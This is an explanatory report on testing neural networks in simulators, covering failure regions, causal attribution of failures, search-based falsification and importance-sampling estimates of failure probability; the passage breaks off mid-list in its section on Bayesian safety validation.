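# Finding where neural networks fail in simulation, and testing what causes the failures

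## Simulators, failure regions and causes

Simulation-based testing of a neural network means running the network in a computer-generated setting, changing that setting, and recording where performance drops. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples, not from handwritten rules, so engineers cannot find its weak spots by reading the code and have to look for them by trial. For cars, aircraft, ships and robots, they run many of these trials in simulators because physical trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Real recordings also cover a limited range of conditions. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) used a public set of dashboard videos in which the weather is always sunny, while their simulator could add rain, snow and fog.

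A tester who has found a region of simulator settings where a neural network fails wants to know the region's boundaries, how often real use will fall inside it, and which of the settings causes the failures. The last question is the hardest, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### Parameters, failures and regions

A simulator parameter is a quantity the tester can set before or during a run, such as the angle of a lamp, the density of fog or the noise in a sensor. The list of values for one run is the parameter vector *x*. Ul Haq and colleagues described each driving scenario with 32 values covering the road, the vehicles, the weather and the surroundings. The system under test is the neural network the tester is examining, either alone or with its controller and sensors.

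A failure is a run that breaks a requirement stated exactly enough for a computer to check. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Such a requirement can be used to compute a robustness score, ρ(*x*), which measures how far a run stayed from breaking it. The score is large when the aircraft stay well apart, small when they nearly come too close, and negative when they do.

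The failure region is then the set of all parameter values with a score below zero:

F = { *x* : ρ(*x*) < 0 }

Some simulators are random, so the same settings can pass on one run and fail on the next. For these simulators, the failure region is the set of values at which failures are much more frequent than elsewhere. Whether or not the simulator is random, the region depends only on the system and the simulator. How much the region matters in practice depends on the operational distribution *p*(*x*), which gives how often each combination of values occurs in real use. A small region that every driver encounters at dusk may be more urgent than a large one that no driver encounters.

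The rest of this report uses an invented example. A driver-monitoring network receives images of a driver's face and outputs whether the driver is looking at the road. The simulator has three parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: head turn *h*, lamp angle *l* and background brightness *b*. The tester draws each one independently, with every value equally likely. The network fails exactly when head turn is above 0.8 and lamp angle is above 0.5, regardless of background brightness.

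A score that fits this description is ρ = max(0.8 − *h*, 0.5 − *l*), which is negative only when both differences are. At a head turn of 0.9 and a lamp angle of 0.3, the score is 0.2, which is a pass. At the same head turn and a lamp angle of 0.6, it is −0.1, which is a failure. The failure region is a box that fills 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the parameter space, so the failure probability under uniform draws is 0.1. If head turns above 0.8 made up only 2 per cent of real driving, the same box would give a failure probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

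### Single images and closed loops

The driver-monitoring network processes one image at a time, and in this simulator its output doesn't affect the next image. Testers call this a single-image, offline or open-loop test. A steering network's output turns the car's wheels, which changes where the car goes and therefore where the camera takes the next image. A test that includes this cycle is a closed-loop run.

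Offline and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. Ul Haq and colleagues took three public steering networks and measured, offline, the average gap between the predicted and correct steering angles. They then tested the same networks in a closed loop by letting them drive a simulated car, and counted a safety violation when the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane. Every large offline error went with a severe violation in the closed loop, but many violations also came from scenarios with only small offline errors, which had added up over time. The team looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace closed-loop testing, and found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71 per cent.

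More recent work attributes this to the structure of the tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a network on the situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it on the situations its own driving produces. Better benchmarks have narrowed the gap. The second version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the model being tested still never receives a view that its own plan produced. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by a team at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop loss tracked closed-loop failure rates within one family of network designs but not across families.

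Closed loops also make causes harder to find. A lamp can lead to a crash by causing one small early error that puts the car where every later image is difficult for the network. The image at the moment of the crash may then show no sign of the lamp.

### What a search can aim for

Corso and colleagues sort the search for failures by its aim:

- Falsification: find any *x* with ρ(*x*) < 0.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all *x* with ρ(*x*) < 0, find the one with the highest *p*(*x*).
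- Failure probability estimation: compute P(fail) = E[1{ρ(*x*) < 0}], where 1{…} equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one, and E is the average over draws from *p*(*x*).

Their formulas describe disturbances that unfold over time, such as a pedestrian's movements, but apply unchanged to a fixed list of settings. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which tests a ship's collision-avoidance system, restates the same aims for both fixed parameters and time-varying inputs.

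For the driver monitor, the single point (0.95, 0.9, 0.2) is enough for falsification. Under uniform draws there is no single most likely failure, since every point in the box is equally likely. If small head turns were more common than large ones, as they surely are in real cars, the most likely failure would be at the edge of the box, just above 0.8. The probability of failure is 0.1. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method that estimates this probability well also completes the other two tasks, because it has to find failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely one. A single failing point, however, gives almost no information about the probability.

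A tester could achieve all of this and still not know whether to blame the lamp or the background.

### Observation, intervention and confounding

The standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) explains the difficulty with an imaginary family of 20 people, some of whom receive a heart transplant. Of the 13 who get a transplant, 7 die, compared with 3 of the 7 who don't, so transplants look harmful. Because the family is imaginary, the book can also list what would have happened to each person with and without a transplant. Ten of the 20 would have died if all had received one, and ten if none had, so the transplant has no average effect on deaths. The death rates differ because sicker people were more likely to get a transplant. Of the 13 recipients, 9 were in critical condition, compared with 3 of the other 7.

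Illness severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome and so can make them appear linked. A causal effect is the difference in outcomes for the same people under two treatments, whereas an observed difference is between separate groups of people, who may differ in other ways.

Finding a variable's causal effect requires an intervention. In the mathematical treatment of causes, each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as replacing that equation with a chosen value. Removing the equation matters as much as setting the value. Suppose a programmer writes a scene script for the driver monitor that copies the lamp angle into the background brightness, so that a high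 lamp always comes with a bright background. Runs with brightness above 0.5 now fail 20 per cent of the time and runs below it never fail, so brightness looks exactly as harmful as the lamp. A tester who deletes the copying line and sets brightness by hand finds a failure rate of 10 per cent at every brightness value.

Links like this one are easy to build. *CausalCity* (2021) describes a driving simulator that lets users introduce weather and time of day as confounders, for example by linking vehicle speed or stopping distance to the amount of water on the road.

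### Why independent random draws reveal causes

When the tester draws a simulator's parameters independently and at random, a difference in failure rate between two settings of a parameter is a causal effect of that parameter in that simulator.

Let *r* stand for everything in a run apart from the lamp angle: the other parameters and the random seeds. The failure rate among runs that happen to have lamp angle *a* is an average over the values of *r* in those runs. If the tester set the lamp to *a* in every run, the failure rate would be an average over all values of *r*. Under independent draws, *r* has the same distribution in both cases, so the two averages are equal. The same holds for any other lamp angle, and so for the difference in failure rate between two angles. Hernán and Robins call the underlying property exchangeability, meaning that the expected rate under each treatment would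 be the same whichever group received it.

In the driver-monitoring example the comparison gives the following.

| Parameter | Failure rate above the cut | Failure rate at or below it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turn (cut at 0.8) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamp angle (cut at 0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Background brightness (cut at 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

These are the rates over infinitely many runs. With 1,000 runs, the rates for bright and dark backgrounds would often differ by about two percentage points by chance alone.

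The lamp's average effect is 0.2, but its effect depends on head turn. When head turn is above 0.8, raising the lamp past 0.5 takes the network from never failing to always failing. At smaller head turns, it changes nothing. This is an interaction, an effect of one parameter that depends on the value of another, so the average depends on which head turns are sampled. If only 2 per cent of runs had a large head turn, the lamp's average effect would fall to 0.02 with the network unchanged. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, describe an interaction in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Extra pedestrians lengthen a journey, and they lengthen it more on busy roads, where cars that stop to let them cross cause queues. Foster and colleagues model this with an equation of the form Y = *a*X + *b*Z + *c*XZ +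 *d*, in which *c* measures how much the effect of X changes with Z.

Randomisation is much easier in a simulator than in medical research, but it is also easy to lose without noticing. Scene parameters are no longer drawn independently when a search steers towards failures or when rules exclude some scenes as invalid. For example, Ul Haq and colleagues allowed no vehicle to exceed 20 km/h on steep curved roads. The rule is sensible, but it means that a plain comparison of fast and slow runs also compares different roads.

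A subtler problem arises when the simulator delivers a different value from the one the tester set. CARLA cannot place a pedestrian on an occupied spot, so a run may contain fewer pedestrians than the tester requested. Foster and colleagues note that, by default, CARLA does not record how many appeared. Randomizing the requested number still yields a causal effect, but it is the effect of the number requested rather than the number that appeared.

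One setting can also drag others along with it. Stokes, Shrier and Steele (2023), in *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem*, re-examined a well-known textbook experiment on how well a neural network learns two mathematical functions of different complexity. One function had 2 inputs and the other 10. To keep the ratio of signal to noise equal, the design needed noise of about 0.29 for one and 0.0000029 for the other, and the performance measure divided by the noise. The result therefore mixed the effect of complexity with the effects of input count and noise level. (Stokes and colleagues suspect a misprint in the textbook's input count; with 2 inputs for both functions they came much closer to the published result.)

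### The cause of one failure

A failure rate describes many runs, but after a crash, an engineer often wants to know what caused that particular crash. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) separates this backward-looking question from the forward-looking one about rates. For example, suppose the driver monitor fails in a run with head turn 0.95 and lamp angle 0.55. Changing the brightness has no effect, but lowering either the head turn or the lamp angle far enough prevents the failure, so neither would have produced it alone.

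The conditions that are enough to cause a failure can differ from those that must be removed to prevent it. Yaacov and colleagues show a simulated car that crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash. The size of the change can matter too, and Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) include it in their definition of a cause in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*. In the failing run above, the lamp has to move by only 0.05 and the head by 0.15.

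### Four claims

A statement such as "the network fails under high lamps" can mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Failures are frequent in this region.
2. This parameter causes them in the simulator.
3. It does so through an error of the network.
4. It does so in the physical world.

Claims about how often failures occur in a region are the easiest to establish, but also the easiest to read too much into. For example, every run fails in the region where head turn is above 0.8, lamp angle is above 0.5 and brightness is above 0.5. Brightness causes none of these failures, but only a comparison that varies brightness independently will show this.

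A parameter can cause failures in the simulator even when the network is not at fault. Sitorus and colleagues, following reliability engineering, define an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. A high lamp might wash out the simulated camera image so much that no network could determine the direction of gaze, or the simulator might mislabel faces lit from that angle. The scoring can also be wrong. CARLA's public leaderboard deducts points for collisions and for running red lights, and Foster and colleagues point out that a fair ranking needs those penalties to work correctly. If they did not, a driving system could score badly without making an error.

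An engineer needs the physical-world claim to name a triggering condition, the safety-standard term for a condition of use that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part. Randomising inside the simulator cannot establish that claim. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the example of black ice, which a simulator may leave out when it computes tyre grip. Even a perfectly randomised experiment in such a simulator would find that ice has no effect.

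A single simulator can also match reality better in some conditions than in others. In *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) measured how well the brightness order of pixels in a small image patch survives a change of conditions, where 1 means the order is fully preserved. In daylight the value was 0.67 in simulation and 0.65 in reality, and at night it was 0.24 and 0.26. At the edges of shadows under changing light, it was 0.09 in simulation and 0.60 in reality. The renderer is more than ten years old and newer ones are surely better, but a tester who had checked it only in daylight and at night would have wrongly trusted it at shadow edges.

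How closely simulated results match real ones can also depend on the network. Ul Haq and colleagues paired simulated drives with similar stretches of real video. For two of their three steering networks, the average errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5 degrees of each other in about 96 per cent of pairs. For the third, this was true of only 66 per cent, and in all the other pairs its error was larger on the simulated images. They suggest this may be because the network had overfitted to the texture of real photographs.

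## Searching for inputs that make the system fail

In falsification, the tester searches for settings that minimise the robustness score, and can stop at the first negative value. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with formal verification, which tries to prove that no input can break the requirement and usually scales badly to large systems.

Engineers train neural networks by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. Testers usually have no such gradient for the robustness score of a simulated run, so they pick some settings, run the simulator and use the score to choose the next settings. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next settings.

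### Turning a requirement into a number

Many requirements concern a whole run and not a single instant. Testers write them in temporal logic, a notation that adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for turning such a formula into a score:

- For "*v* is at most *d*", the score at each moment is *d* − *v*.
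- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two scores. For "not A", flip the sign.
- For "always A", take the lowest score of A over the period.
- For "eventually A", take the highest score of A over the period.

The requirement "the distance never falls below 2 metres" means that the distance is always at least 2, so its score is

ρ = min over *t* of (distance(*t*) − 2)

The score depends only on the smallest distance in a run. If the distances are 6, 3.5, 2.4 and 3 metres, the score is 0.4 and the run passes. If they are 6, 3, 1.5 and 2.5 metres, the score is −0.5 and the run fails.

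The operators can also be nested. In one benchmark that Kundu and colleagues used, cars follow one another in a line. From any moment up to time 70, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 at some point in the next 30 time units. Each 30-unit window's score is its highest value of (gap − 15), and the overall score is the lowest of these.

Scoring a classifier of single images requires no time operators. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted the highest confidence in any wrong digit from the confidence in the right one, so the score is negative when the network gives a wrong digit the highest confidence.

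The formula for the score affects how easily a search succeeds. In the driver-monitoring example, ρ = max(0.8 − *h*, 0.5 − *l*). At a head turn of *h* = 0.5 and a lamp angle of *l* = 0.4, the score is 0.3. Raising the head turn to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.2, so the search can continue in that direction. Raising the lamp angle to 0.6 instead leaves the score at 0.3, so a search that changes one parameter at a time would have no basis for moving the lamp, although the failure depends on it.

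*Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) tested different ways of combining a score derived from the requirement with one that an engineer wrote by hand. In 34 of 39 test problems, the choice of method changed the share of searches that found a failure. The change ranged from 2 to 62 percentage points and averaged about 24.

### Evolutionary search with several objectives

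A tester often cares about more than one quantity. For an automated parking system, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati scored how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment. Adding the two scores would require deciding how many metres should count as much as one metre per second. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, avoids that decision by keeping the scores separate.

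It relies on dominance. Suppose run A passes the pedestrian at 0.5 metres and 1 m/s, run B at 1.2 metres and 2.5 m/s, and run C at 1.5 metres and 2 m/s. Run B dominates run C because it is both closer and faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses the algorithm in a typical way. In one of its scenarios, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, and the three parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk.

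1. Draw 20 scenarios that spread evenly over the range of each parameter.
2. Simulate each one and compute its scores.
3. Choose parents through small contests that favour the more dangerous scenarios.
4. Combine the parameter values of two parents to make new scenarios.
5. Shift each parameter of the new scenarios slightly, with a probability of about one in three.
6. Simulate the new scenarios, decide which ones survive, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

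In step 6, NSGA-II first keeps the runs on the Pareto front, then those that only the front dominates, and so on. Among runs of equal rank, it keeps those whose scores are farthest from their neighbours' scores. Two runs with very different scores can have nearly the same parameter values, so this rule does little to spread the search over the failure region.

### Search guided by a learned model

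Genetic search can require hundreds or thousands of simulations. When each simulation takes minutes, fitting a surrogate can save time. A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the score from the settings, so that only the settings that look promising are simulated.

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that also states its own uncertainty. For any untested setting *x*, it gives a predicted score μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*). A common rule is to simulate next the setting with the lowest value of

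μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*)

where a larger κ favours unexplored areas. With κ = 1, a setting with a predicted score of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.1, and beats one with a prediction of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gets 0.25. The tester simulates the chosen setting, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats. This tends to work well with a handful of parameters and less well with dozens.

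Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues used model-guided search to look for ways a malicious driver at the head of a line of cars could cause a crash among the cars behind without being involved in it. Their earlier work limited the attacker to fixed patterns, such as stop-and-go driving. When they let the attacker choose throttle or brake freely at each moment, they found manoeuvres that the earlier search had missed.

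Kundu and colleagues use a decision tree as the surrogate. They fit it to the results of random simulations, and it splits the parameter space into boxes, each with an average score. They pick the box with a negative average, or the one nearest zero if there is none, and read the conditions that define it from the tree. For the driver monitor, these might be head turn above 0.79 and lamp angle above 0.52. They simulate random settings inside that box and, if too few of them fail, add the results to the data and refit the tree.

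The tree-guided search found failures for 33 of 37 benchmark requirements. These requirements mostly concerned conventional systems, such as a car's automatic transmission, but five concerned systems that used neural networks trained for the benchmark. A version of the search with neural-network surrogates found failures for only 14, partly because it could not handle many of the requirements. For two requirements, none of 2,000 random runs failed, but the tree-guided search found a failure in all ten attempts.

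The search generally needed more simulations than competing tools, but once it had found one failure, it needed few more simulations to find others. In an aircraft benchmark, it found the first failure after 400 simulations and the first 50 after 500. It draws new runs from the boxes that the tree has selected, so many of those 50 may be the same failure with slightly different input values.

A surrogate can also predict a yes-or-no outcome, which is simpler than a score. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a fast, crude simulator and a slow, detailed one would agree on whether a scenario fails. They ran a scenario in the slow simulator only when the classifier predicted disagreement or its confidence was low. Counting only failures confirmed in the slow simulator, this method found on average 2.1 times as many as using the slow simulator alone.

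### Near-misses and adversaries in driving tests

Foresee, described in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), starts from runs in which nothing went wrong. It finds moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian came close to the car under test and ranks them by how easily they could have become collisions. It then reruns a short stretch around each of the riskiest moments with a small change, either swapping a nearby vehicle for a different model or giving the closest vehicle a random steering angle.

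In 34,416 simulations in CARLA, Foresee exposed about 129 per cent more failures than a version that picked risky moments at random, and found them 2.49 times as fast. It exposed 38 per cent more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, and found them 1.42 times as fast. Combining Foresee with DriveFuzz, a tool that mutates whole scenarios, raised the number of failures found by up to 94 per cent.

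Some of these failures may be weak evidence of a flaw in the driving system. The steering angle can take any value the simulator accepts, including full lock, and a car that suddenly swerves into the next lane may be impossible to avoid. Naziri and Stocco check that a swapped vehicle fits into its gap and that their changes stay within the simulator's limits, but neither check shows that a good driver could have prevented the collision.

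Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, take on this problem directly. They count a collision as valid only if the other car left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. For two cars in the same lane, with the car under test behind, that distance is

*d* = (*v*_f² − *v*_l²) / 2*a* + *v*_f τ + *d*_min

where *v*_f and *v*_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, *a* is the braking strength (5 m/s²), τ the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and *d*_min a margin of 5 metres. If the car under test is driving at 25 m/s and another cuts in at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 40 metres can count as a failure of the driving system, while a crash after a cut-in at 20 metres does not. The rules also exclude collisions in which the other car speeds up and hits the car under test from behind.

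Humeniuk and colleagues search in two steps. They first train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for valid collisions. The adversary controls one car on a two-lane road and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. A genetic algorithm then replays its successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, while the car under test reacts afresh each time. The second step matters because a manoeuvre that is harmless from one starting gap can cause a crash from another.

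Together, the two steps found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, with the same number of tests. To remove near-duplicates, the team described each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns for each of the two driving controllers they tested.

Both controllers received the exact positions and speeds of the two cars, so none of these failures involves a misread camera image. Whether a crash counts as a valid failure also depends on the numbers in the formula. With a reaction time of 1 second instead of 0.2, the safe distance in the example above would be 52.5 metres, and the crash after the cut-in at 40 metres would no longer count.

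### Does the search cover the failure region?

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue that searches based on Pareto fronts are badly suited to finding where failures occur, which is a different task from finding many failures. With two scores, the Pareto front is at most a curve, while the failing runs fill an area. Similarly, if there are *n* parameters and none is redundant, the settings that produce the front have at most *n* − 1 dimensions, while the failure region has *n*. A search that converges on the front therefore covers only a thin slice of the failure region.

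This argument describes where the search ends, but a search tries many other settings on the way, so the team counted every failure found at any stage. They tested the parking system by varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. They first simulated a grid of 15,625 settings to locate the failures. They then gave each method 2,000 simulations and measured its coverage as the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the method had found, with lower values being better.

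| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random search | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with added diversity | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Particle swarm is another search method that uses Pareto fronts. The version with added diversity rewards settings far from those already tried and replaces some of the weakest settings with random ones. Random search had the best average in every row. However, its lead over NSGA-II under the strictest definition could be due to chance, as could its lead over the version with added diversity in the last two rows. On the digit classifier, random search covered the failures significantly better than all three alternatives under every definition.

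In one run with the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. NSGA-II's failures were bunched together, while those from random search were spread across the region. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, so it is still the better choice for a tester who needs one quickly.

The result should hold only where failures are fairly common. Random draws land in each part of a failure region in proportion to its size, so other methods are unlikely to cover the region better, provided some of the draws land in it. At a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, 2,000 draws yield about eight failures. If one setting in a million failed, 2,000 draws would almost certainly yield none, and a guided search that found even a small part of the region would be far more useful.

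Later studies have mostly tried to make the search more diverse, with mixed results. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) used rendered car interiors to test models that describe what a camera sees, including the driver's emotion and whether the seat belt is on. Its genetic search rewarded both wrong answers and scenes unlike earlier ones, and achieved up to 10 times the failure rate of random search and up to 3.6 times its coverage. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a similar approach found many more failures than random search but only matched its average coverage of 78 per cent.

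Searches often find similar failures because they keep returning to inputs like those that have already caused failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that one method finds many failures with little variety because, once it has a failing case, it concentrates on altering that case. A more accurate surrogate can even reduce the variety. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a simulated car for which less accurate surrogates led a genetic search to more kinds of failure. A plausible reason is that the accurate surrogate kept the search near one road where small changes reproduced the same crash, while noisier predictions let it move away from that road.

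### What a counterexample proves

A single failing run, or counterexample, proves that the system can fail in this simulator. If the settings and random seeds were saved, an engineer can usually replay the run and examine what went wrong.

Searching for failures does not estimate how often the system fails. In the parking experiment, 429 of NSGA-II's 2,000 runs failed, or about 21 per cent, compared with only 3.6 per cent of the grid. Because NSGA-II was searching for failures, its failure rate mostly reflects how well it found them. A cluster of counterexamples also does not show how far the failure region extends, since the cluster may end where the search stopped exploring.

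The cause of the failures also remains unknown, and a genetic search can make an irrelevant feature look like the cause. Suppose the first failing setting it finds for the driver monitor has a background brightness of 0.2. The search uses that setting as a parent, and the offspring inherit values close to 0.2. Brightness doesn't affect the score, so selection doesn't favor other values. After a few generations most of the failures may have dark backgrounds, and a tester who looked only at them could conclude that darkness causes the failures.

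A search that finds no failure proves much less than one that finds a failure. If 0.1 per cent of settings fail, 2,000 random draws miss all of them about 14 per cent of the time, and if only 0.01 per cent fail, this rises to about 82 per cent. Guided searches can miss failures too. In one experiment in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025), a guided search found a failure in eight of ten attempts and random search in seven, so a single run of either could have found none. The tree-guided search of Kundu and colleagues never found a failure for one of the car-following requirements, while another tool found one in all ten attempts, after about 1,350 simulations on average.

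Even an exhaustive search covers only the parameters it was given. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes a standard test in which the car ahead brakes. The test varies the speeds of the two cars but leaves out roadworks, which make failure considerably more likely. A system could pass at every combination of speeds and still crash at roadworks.

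## Estimating how likely failure is

A guided search favours failures, so to estimate how often a system will fail, a tester has to draw settings from the operational distribution *p*(*x*), or draw them some other way and correct for the difference.

Written as an integral over all settings, the failure probability is

P_fail = ∫ 1{ρ(*x*) < 0} *p*(*x*) d*x*

The failure distribution is the operational distribution restricted to failures and rescaled so that it adds up to 1:

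*p*\*(*x*) = 1{ρ(*x*) < 0} *p*(*x*) / P_fail

The failure distribution gives the settings to expect once a failure has occurred. In the version of the driver monitor example where head turns above 0.8 make up 2 per cent of driving, the failure probability is 0.01. If all turns above 0.8 are equally common, the failure distribution is spread evenly over the failing box.

### The cost of plain random sampling

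The simplest method, called Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw *n* settings from *p*(*x*), simulate them and divide the number of failures by *n*.

Suppose 2,000 runs produce no failure. If the true failure probability is P, the chance of this result is (1 − P)^2000, which is above 5 per cent only when P is below 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or about 0.0015. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.15 per cent, or about one run in 670. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

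*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for *k* failures. This bound is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures is at least a chosen value, here 5 per cent. With three failures in 2,000 runs, the bound is about 0.39 per cent.

An estimate needs even more runs than a bound. With *n* runs and a failure probability of P, the relative standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate is √((1 − P)/(*n*P)), so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100/P runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10^−r takes 10^(r+2) samples. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran two billion simulations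 of a lunar lander that misses its landing pad about 5.6 times in ten million. The simulations took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws settings from a different distribution *q*(*x*), called the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) inside the integral gives

P_fail = ∫ 1{ρ(*x*) < 0} [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*

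The probability of failure is the average, over draws from *q*, of a quantity that equals the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) for failing runs and 0 for passing ones. The estimate from *n* runs is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by *n*. A failing run whose setting is ten times as common under the proposal as in real use counts as a tenth of a failure. The formula holds only if *q* gives some probability to every failure that can occur under *p*.

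For the driver monitor, suppose the tester raises the share of head turns larger than 0.8 from 2 per cent to 50 per cent. Runs with a large head turn then have weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and all the others have weight 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 1,000 runs produce 262 failures, all of them at large head turns, the estimate is 262 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.0105, close to the true 0.01. The standard error is about 5.5 per cent of the true value. With 1,000 plain random runs it would be about 31 per cent, and reaching the same precision would take about 33,000 of them.

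Good proposals are harder to build for long runs, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each time step. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps multiplies to more than 17,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method in which the proposal depends on the current state of the simulation. On four test systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than Monte Carlo or existing importance sampling methods.

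### How a poor proposal misleads

A proposal that misses part of the failure region can give an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose a sensor error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the error is above 3 or below −2. The true failure probability is 0.00135 + 0.02275 = 0.0241. A tester who knows only about the failures above 3 might draw errors from a normal distribution centred on 3 with the same standard deviation. This proposal produces a value below −2 about once in 3.5 million draws. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will almost certainly be near 0.00135, about one-eighteenth of the true value, while the error calculated from the spread of the results will be about 2 per cent.

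Importance sampling is still correct on average here, but only because one of those very rare draws would carry a weight of more than 36,000.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. They also demonstrate it with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple proposal to the worst cases so far. On a test problem with two main ways to fail, a proposal with one peak settled on one of them. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, even though their apparent relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. A proposal with two peaks did well, but a tester usually doesn't know how many peaks the proposal needs.

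A partial safeguard is to draw some of the settings from the operational distribution itself. Dietrich and colleagues use the mixture

*q*(*x*) = α*s*(*x*) + (1 − α)*p*(*x*)

where *s* concentrates on suspected failures. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 in the sensor example, about 11 of every 1,000 draws would fall below −2, and the tester would notice the second region. A missed region with a probability of one in a million would probably stay hidden, however, because the plain draws wouldn't reach it either.

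The gain from importance sampling also depends on how rare failures are. For a simulated quadrotor that failed about 1.37 per cent of the time, Dietrich and colleagues used a million runs with importance sampling to get an upper bound of 1.38 per cent on the failure rate. Plain sampling with the same number of runs gave a bound of 1.43 per cent, which is only slightly looser.

### Bayesian safety validation

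The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every run would then fail and have a weight of exactly P_fail, so one run would be enough. A tester would have to know P_fail already to do this, but can learn an approximation of the failure distribution during testing.

Moss and colleagues do this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They fit a Gaussian process, a common surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, to runs recorded only as pass or fail. For each setting it predicts a probability of failure. In every round they choose three new settings:

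1. One where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for settings that are common in real use. This looks for failure regions not yet seen.
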